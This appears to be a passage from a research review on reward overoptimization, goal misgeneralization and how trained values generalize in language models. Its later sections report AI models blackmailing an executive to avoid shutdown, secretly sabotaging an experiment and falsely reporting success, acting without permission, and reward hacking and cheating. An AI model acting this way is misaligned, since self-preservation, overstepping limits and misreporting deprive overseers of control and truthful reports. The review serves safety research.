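If Alice earns 0.6 on the training questions, Bob earns 0 and each has a probability of one half, the average is 0.3. Alice's probability then changes at a rate of +0.15 and Bob's at −0.15, and Bob's eventually shrinks toward zero. A third character who answered every question would earn as much as Alice in training and also do well on label B. The reward doesn't favor either of them, but the model ends up as Alice because the first stage of training did not include the third character.

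In a larger version with 20 characters and six labels, training on three labels brought accuracy to about 60% on those three and to zero on the others. Another version labeled the questions by year. Each character answered only questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, and two rounds of training on newer questions moved the model from one cutoff to the next. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. No character answered those questions, so selecting among the characters could not have helped.

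These experiments prove that a model's training score can rise while its performance collapses elsewhere, even when it has the skills for both. They cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers built in the failure themselves. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial. They got the same basic result with models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels, but found it hard to combine such changes in one experiment. The trained models are still useful for testing methods meant to predict or prevent these failures, since the researchers know in advance where each model will fail.

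### Remedies tested in training

Adding the missing variety to training later doesn't always remove a wrong goal. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. Afterward, Qwen2.5-3B almost stopped contradicting its own reasoning on math problems, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of a small set of questions from other subjects.

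Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested **minimax-regret training** as a way to find the informative levels while the agent trains. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets, and the method is meant to minimize the agent's largest regret. A second program, the adversary, keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary will tend to select levels with the cheese elsewhere.

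In theory this solves the problem for levels that the adversary can select, provided the reward is correct in each of them. An agent that can see the whole level could have zero regret in every one. If training reduces its regret to at most 0.02 in every level, its average reward will be within 0.02 of the best possible for any mixture of those levels. The guarantee doesn't cover a case like the frozen body, because nobody could supply the correct reward for it.

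In the cheese task, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. Every minimax-regret method succeeded when only 1% did, and some needed even fewer. The strongest version worked in all three tasks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. However, it had the unrealistic advantage of another program that solved each maze to find the best possible reward.

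Without such a solver, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's highest score so far. This failed in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training, keys were usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible was a good strategy. The informative levels had many keys and few chests, and the agent seldom scored well in them by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret, and one of the minimax-regret methods did worse than ordinary training.

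Armstrong and colleagues applied concept extrapolation to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without reward, and produced two candidate goals: reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The result supports Armstrong's view that most of the difficulty is in producing a good candidate. But the algorithm that produced the candidates is proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and the test covers only one game.

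In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues found that the internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn every reward without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level, so moving the coin may have changed nothing that these methods could measure.

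## How strong optimization pushes a learned value past its limits

In CoinRun, the experimenters created the new situation by moving the coin. An optimizer can create one by itself, because it searches for whatever scores highest, and some answers score highest only because of errors in the score.

Developers often train language models with a **reward model**, a network trained on human or AI judgments to score answers. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers, but the selected answer tends to be more unusual as n grows.

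*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a model answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge. A much larger reward model, used as the standard of quality, scored the tornado far below the sponge. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about potholes, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge. The large model is clearly an imperfect standard too. Results on single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

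### Selection yields less than the score suggests

Suppose the score is a proxy that equals an answer's true quality plus an independent random error. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.75, and both follow a normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.8 with quality. An answer 3 standard deviations up on the score, roughly the best of 450, scores 3.75 above average. Its expected quality is

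3.75 × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error) = 3.75 × 0.64 = 2.4

The remaining 1.35 is luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

This effect makes quality rise less than the score, but selecting harder still helps. An answer 4 standard deviations above average on the score would be 3.2 above average on quality. Some errors have no effect on selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

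The result depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 10,000 gets an undeserved bonus of 10 and the rest have no error.

| Answers generated | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 3.2 |

With 1,000 answers, usually none has the bonus. With 10,000, at least one usually does, and selection picks it whatever its quality. With 10 million, about 1,000 have it, and selection picks the best of them.

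Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, so that ever larger errors keep turning up, average quality ends up back where it started as the selection threshold rises. With light-tailed errors, quality can keep rising without limit. They examined two reward models whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

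### When the score and the target part ways

In the second effect, the relation between the proxy and the target changes outside the familiar range. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

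Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call the first regressional and the second extremal.

The relation between the proxy and the true reward can also reverse because the optimizer can no longer improve everything at once. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. In a simplified version, a writer divides one unit of effort between accuracy and polish. The true reward is accuracy + 0.2 × polish, and the proxy is 0.8 × accuracy + polish. The optimizer always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

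| | Accuracy | Polish | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All effort in use | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Highest possible proxy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

At first both rewards rise, because more effort improves both qualities. Once all the effort is in use, the only way to raise the proxy is to trade accuracy for polish. Gaining the last 9% of the proxy reduces the true reward by nearly two thirds, although neither formula has changed.

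### Ordinary and extreme moral cases

Scott Alexander applies the idea to ethics in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries are happiest depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word "happiness" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and those cases don't determine which of these measures the word refers to. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they had learned different concepts.

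Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules mostly agree that charity is good and that stealing from the poor is bad. Their views diverge completely when taken to extremes. Alexander imagines a utilitarian universe full of rats on heroin and a religious one in which everybody sings hymns forever. He compares the views to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

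He also sees that the comparison with grip strength fails here. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, which is the first effect. But a believer would consider the universe of drugged rats an abomination rather than second best. This is the second effect, in which the concept of a good outcome has split apart.

Alexander says the problem applies only to people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. If there are independent moral facts, one of the lines may be correct, though we still couldn't tell which from ordinary cases alone.

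One commenter replied that anyone who proposes a moral answer should also describe the worlds in which it works, in effect its regime of validity. Another suggested scaling several moral views so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choosing the action whose worst rating is highest, a rule much like Armstrong's caution.

### A measured limit for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization can go before it does harm. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each small model and checked the results with the large one.

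To measure the amount of optimization, they used the **KL divergence** between the optimized model and the starting model. If P(x) is the probability that the optimized model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For example, if a model now gives only the answers that used to make up a tenth of its output, in the same proportions as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

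With d as the square root of the divergence, they found that best-of-n selection closely follows

true reward = d(α − βd)

where the reward is the gain over the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| d | Divergence (nats) | Samples, n | True reward | True reward if β were 0 |
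|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 4 |

Further optimization does harm from d = 2 onward, before the breakdown scale of d = 4, which physicists define as the point where the correction is as large as the leading term.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the second effect, because it makes the true reward fall. The first effect only lowers α below the slope of the proxy score. As the reward models grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell. A smaller β moves the peak to a much larger number of samples. If β in the example were 0.125, the peak would be at 24 million samples instead of 147.

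More training data also helped, though the pattern was less clean. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

For reinforcement learning, a different formula, d(α − β log d), fitted better. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. We can therefore infer little about one method's safe limit in nats from another's.

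Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. In principle, data from even weaker optimization could be enough to locate the peak. In the invented case, both constants can be worked out from true rewards of 0.4375 at d = 0.5 and 0.75 at d = 1. However, measuring 0.79 instead of 0.75 would move the predicted peak from 147 samples to about 8,000.

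### How general the peak is

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about equally well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

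True reward doesn't always peak and then fall under strong optimization. Karwowski and colleagues saw true reward fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

They also present a theorem that under best-of-n selection the true reward changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward is. This is too strong as stated. In the example with the rare bonus, quality rises, falls and then rises again, and capping quality at some high value would not change that. The conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that assumption, a developer who sees the true reward falling can't be sure it will keep falling.

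### Scoring a model that keeps changing

During reinforcement learning, the model's answers drift away from those that the reward model learned from. One remedy is to collect new judgments and retrain the reward model along the way. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. Under these assumptions, retraining reduces the harm from the second effect but not from the first.

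Many systems also use a **critic**, a network that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed, so that training can reward the steps that helped. A critic's target moves as the model improves, because a half-finished proof that a weak model would probably ruin may be safe with a stronger one. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, compared ordinary critics, which output a number immediately, with generative critics, which write out their reasoning first. They trained both on one set of math problems and measured the squared error of their estimates on that set and three others:

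| Problems | Shift from training | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (math) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier math) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder math) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was much larger on unfamiliar problems, though it was slightly smaller at the greatest shift than at the moderate one. The generative critic also picked the best of eight possible next steps 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

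Shan and colleagues think this explains why models trained with the generative critic increasingly outperformed those trained with an ordinary critic, finishing at an average of 51.9% on six math tests against 50.4%. But the table covers shifts between sets of problems and doesn't show how each critic's accuracy changed as the model it was judging drifted. The critics also learned from whether final answers were correct, so a better critic does not fix a wrong reward.

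### Predicting the peak without the true reward

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the number of samples at which the average true reward stops rising. It requires a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, which has to be collected only once. The answers can come from the starting model, because best-of-n selection only chooses among answers that this model already gives. But the set must include enough high-scoring answers. Best-of-147 selection typically picks from the top 0.7% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 contains only about seven of those.

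Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treating each as a direction. The rule stops optimization when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below its steepest possible gain times the sine of that angle. In the writing example, the angle is about 40°, and the rule stops the optimizer when all the effort is in use. If the true reward had been within 6° of the proxy, continuing would have been safe. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also fails if the assumed angle is too small, and estimating the angle directly requires some true rewards.

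The amount of training data gives another clue. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reason that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If the qualities of answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats, or ten times as many samples in best-of-n selection.

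They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak grew with the square root of log M, which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation, though plain log M often fitted about as well. These fits describe the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurs. The ideal scorer in their theory never makes the true reward fall, because it gives an average score to any answer it knows nothing about. The theory therefore estimates where further optimization stops helping, but not where it starts to do harm, which depends on how wrong a real reward model is about unfamiliar answers.

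Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to reduce that harm without locating the peak. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The prediction error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the score. Correctness was the true reward:

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
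|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, at its peak | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model alone, 512 samples | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 samples | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 samples | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty needs no labels and removed much of the fall. But on the two tests that the second network had not trained on, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The penalty's benefit also depends on its weight. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8, and choosing the weight requires knowing some correct answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a gentler kind of selection, which favors high scores without always taking the highest, helped only modestly when robots chose among 75 possible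 actions.

The proxy alone is enough to predict which answers optimization will make more common. An ideal form of reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ is the strength of optimization. If λ is 3 and one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 20-fold. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which robot behaviors training will amplify. People can then inspect those behaviors before training, but they still have to judge whether the behaviors are good.

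Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a firm limit on optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of this argument with a proof that, for any fixed amount of information about the true reward, some proxy helps an optimizer of limited ability. However, a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe when it maximizes a proxy with only that much information.

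Maier and colleagues' claim is too strong for a familiar task where developers can sample the true reward, since Gao and colleagues predicted results well beyond their data. The claim is more convincing for broad values such as honesty or human welfare. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. In the extreme moral cases that Alexander describes, people don't agree on a true reward, so developers have nothing to calibrate the proxy against.

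## How far values trained into language models reach

Nobody can write down a true reward for honesty or human welfare, so developers teach language models such values mostly through examples. The examples cover only a small share of the situations a model will encounter. Researchers study how far a value extends by training it in one setting and then testing the model in settings that resemble the original less and less.

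Many of these experiments use tests of **agentic misalignment**, in which a model works as an agent inside a fictional company. In one, the model handles the company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or blackmail him. Almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't blackmail him, so the test has a clear standard for failure, unlike cases such as the frozen body.

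### Safety training that covered only chat

In 2025, researchers found that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failure mostly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That training had worked well while people used models mainly for chat, but it gave Claude little guidance on how to behave as an agent.

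Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime by training it on near-copies of those tests. They had Claude write scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these transcripts lowered the average rate of misbehavior across the tests only from 22% to 15%.

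For the next set, they gave the model that wrote the responses an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and work within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts still behaved well, but it also explained why. In one, it said that the people it worked for were judging it by an unfair measure, but it decided to object through proper channels because changing the performance data would mean falsifying records. Training on this set lowered the rate to about 3%.

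| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests with correct behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with correct behavior and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

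The examples in the last row look least like the tests. In them, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule for a reasonable purpose, and the model, which has nothing at stake, only gives advice. Yet this set matched the near-copies with one twenty-eighth as much text.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The last step in preparing the set was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

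Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such data, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. As with an over-optimized reward model, the score improved more than the behavior it was supposed to measure. The model trained on advice did better in a broader audit than the models trained on near-copies, so its good behavior probably extends to more situations.

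### What a model falls back on

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues propose that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where it has seen few safety examples. It may treat the email about Kyle as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as an AI in such a story would, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly.

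In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named "Claude". This suggests that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character, although the model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and then gave it ordinary chat training. This model misbehaved much less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories did not target the situations in the tests. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These two rates are not comparable with the 22% above because they cover only blackmail and come from models with little other training.

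Their argument that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem is weaker. They base it on behavior improving throughout that training. But they used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so the experiment can't rule out that training for coding or other skills contributed.

Some of the gap came from the form of the exercises rather than their ethical content. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests.

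A model can also learn what Claude's values are without treating them entirely as its own. After training on the documents, models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

### Documents that explain the examples

Training examples often fit several values equally well, the same underspecification that misled the maze and game agents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to remove this ambiguity before a model trains on the examples. A model spec is a developer's description of how its models should behave. They first train the model on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then on examples of the behavior.

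Researchers trained two copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were consistent with either value, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

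Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment in two larger models:

| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The training examples were short conversations, while the tests involved tools and long tasks, so the format of the tests was new to the models. The subject was familiar, because Li and colleagues had written the spec specifically about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, drawing in part on Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. The result therefore shows a value extending to a new format more than to a new moral problem. The advantage of using the documents may also shrink with more training. Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehavior without them when trained on up to 80,000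 examples with written-out reasoning.

They also compared ways of writing a spec. After training on a spec with five bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened at a rate of 20%. The rate fell to 12% when the spec divided each rule into many detailed ones, and to 2% when a spec of about the same length as the detailed one explained the reasons for each rule instead. This suggests that a model is less likely to twist a rule if it has learned the rule's purpose. The experiment doesn't settle the old argument over rules versus judgment, because adding either detailed rules or reasons reduced misbehavior overall.

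### Why OpenAI found a smaller effect

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, training documents had much less influence on behavior. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs make good choices. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that make bad choices, and a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on math, coding and reasoning.

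| Tests, from nearest to furthest | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions behind the documents | Good documents did best, no documents came next and bad documents did worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | The same order, with smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five, and neither did worse than no documents |
| Tests of agents | No significant difference on average |

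Anthropic may have been more successful because of what its documents contained. Its larger sets described in detail the character that the model would later play, and many of the stories narrated how an AI felt and thought through ordinary difficult conversations. OpenAI's documents showed various fictional AIs facing a choice in a safety dilemma. They also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so the reasons given in Anthropic's documents aren't enough to explain the difference in results. The amount of text can't explain it either, since 14 million tokens of stories had a clear effect in Anthropic's work.

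Later training is probably a larger part of the explanation. Anthropic followed the documents with general chat data, some of it about avoiding harm, and in one experiment the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents worked much better when a model also saw examples that put them into practice, which OpenAI's models never did. In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning affected behavior more than the documents did.

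The tests also differed. Anthropic's tests measure whether an agent commits an obvious wrong to reach its goal. OpenAI's tests of agents include checks for secret rule-breaking, as well as coding tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

The two laboratories' results are closer on blackmail, which both tested. OpenAI's model with good documents behaved better than the one with bad documents, and both behaved substantially better than the one with none. If even documents about badly behaved AIs can reduce blackmail, some of the benefit of Anthropic's stories may come from making the subject more prominent, however the AI in the story behaves. Kutasov and colleagues compared their stories with no stories, so they cannot separate this effect from that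 of the AI's example. Neither laboratory changed the documents, the later training and the tests one at a time, so how much each contributed remains uncertain.

### Narrow lessons that spread too widely

Training can also affect a model's behavior much more broadly than anyone intended. In **emergent misalignment**, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models became severely misaligned in general (recounted in Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*). Training models to flatter users or to exploit flaws in their rewards has had similar effects.

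One explanation is underspecification. Examples of insecure code fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be an assistant that is willing to harm its users". If a model already has a concept of such a character from pretraining, adopting the whole character may be easier than learning one isolated habit.

Training a model to have good values can have unwanted effects. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic made more errors, flattered users more and became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who trains only for warmth may get less honesty, even if no training example rewards dishonesty.

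The same tendency to spread can be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of data on good traits into ordinary reinforcement learning at OpenAI. The traits included honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They tested the model on 53 other benchmarks, in areas such as deception, cheating and harmful advice. It did better on 44 of them than a model with the same amount of ordinary training.

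Training on conversations about health alone also improved the model's scores on tests for deception and cheating outside health. In the reverse experiment, the trait data contained no health or science conversations, and the model still improved on health tests that physicians had helped design. Good behavior therefore transferred from one field to others, just as bad behavior learned from bad medical advice had in OpenAI's earlier work on emergent misalignment.

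The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Prompts that told it to play a harmful character affected it less, while prompts that asked for helpful behavior worked as well as before. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained it on bad medical advice. Its answers on health got worse, though somewhat less than those of a comparison model, and its behavior in other fields held up far better. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the protection, as they acknowledge.

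### Predicting what else a value will change

If training on one value changes others, developers would like to know which ones before they start. Liu and colleagues measured this for 66 values from Claude's constitution. They trained four open models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and tested them in situations where two values recommend different actions. Suppose a model's score for honesty is a before it trains on another value and a′ afterward. They define the effect as

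(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if honesty rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap. If it falls to 0.3, the effect is −0.5.

They then tried to predict these effects from how similar two values are. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. To measure it, they subtracted the average activity for responses that oppose a value from the average for responses that support it, much as researchers find a truth direction, and then compared the resulting directions. A model can therefore learn two values quite differently even when they sound alike to people.

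A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how side effects rank. No measure of similarity could exceed a correlation of about 0.89 here, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty may change loyalty by a different amount than training on loyalty changes honesty.

The measure was also useful for choosing sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then planted in each conversation a message in which the model seemed to have already abandoned them. Models trained on sets of values with more similar directions tended to return to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43.

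### Values in chat and values in action

The values a model expresses in an answer may differ from those that guide its actions. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, gave four models the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with tools, and the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. A questionnaire given in chat is therefore a poor guide to what the same model will do as an agent.

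An agent's values also depend on its **harness**, the software that connects the model to tools and manages its work. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and scored how strongly their actions followed each of 31 values. Most models average between 5 and 7. In 74% of the 93 model-value pairs, the score varied by more than 1 point across harnesses. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 3.50 for purity in one harness and 7.03 in another. The same harness could raise a value in one model and lower it in another, so developers can't correct for a harness's effect with a fixed adjustment.

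Dong and colleagues say these shifts are comparable to the differences between model families, which they put at 0.33 to 1.25 points. That comparison exaggerates the harness's importance, because the family differences are averaged over many values, and averages vary less than single scores. On purity alone, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 8.40 and Grok 4.20 scored 3.27 in the same harness, so the choice of model can matter at least as much as the harness.

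These shifts are not necessarily failures, because the tasks set values such as loyalty and fairness against each other and often have no right answer. But the shifts show that a developer who measures a model's priorities in one harness cannot assume the same priorities in another.

Tests with clearer standards also reveal failures in models that pass the older tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new scenarios after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail by its own models in testing. In one scenario, an AI laboratory is about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent running the experiment has objected, but the project leader has overruled it.

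Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure would have no effect, and then reported success. It intervened openly in another eight runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the older agentic misalignment tests, intervened without permission in eight of 20 runs, though it always told the team.

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had adjusted this scenario especially against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it might act differently in real work. But the results show that a score of 0% on one set of scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

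### Teams that act less safely than one agent

A model's behavior can also change when it works alongside copies of itself. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if untreated. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

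The agents have to choose between safety and cost because they cannot meet both goals. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 across all 100 patients. At an average of $1,000, even a perfect program could treat only 14, half of those who need it.

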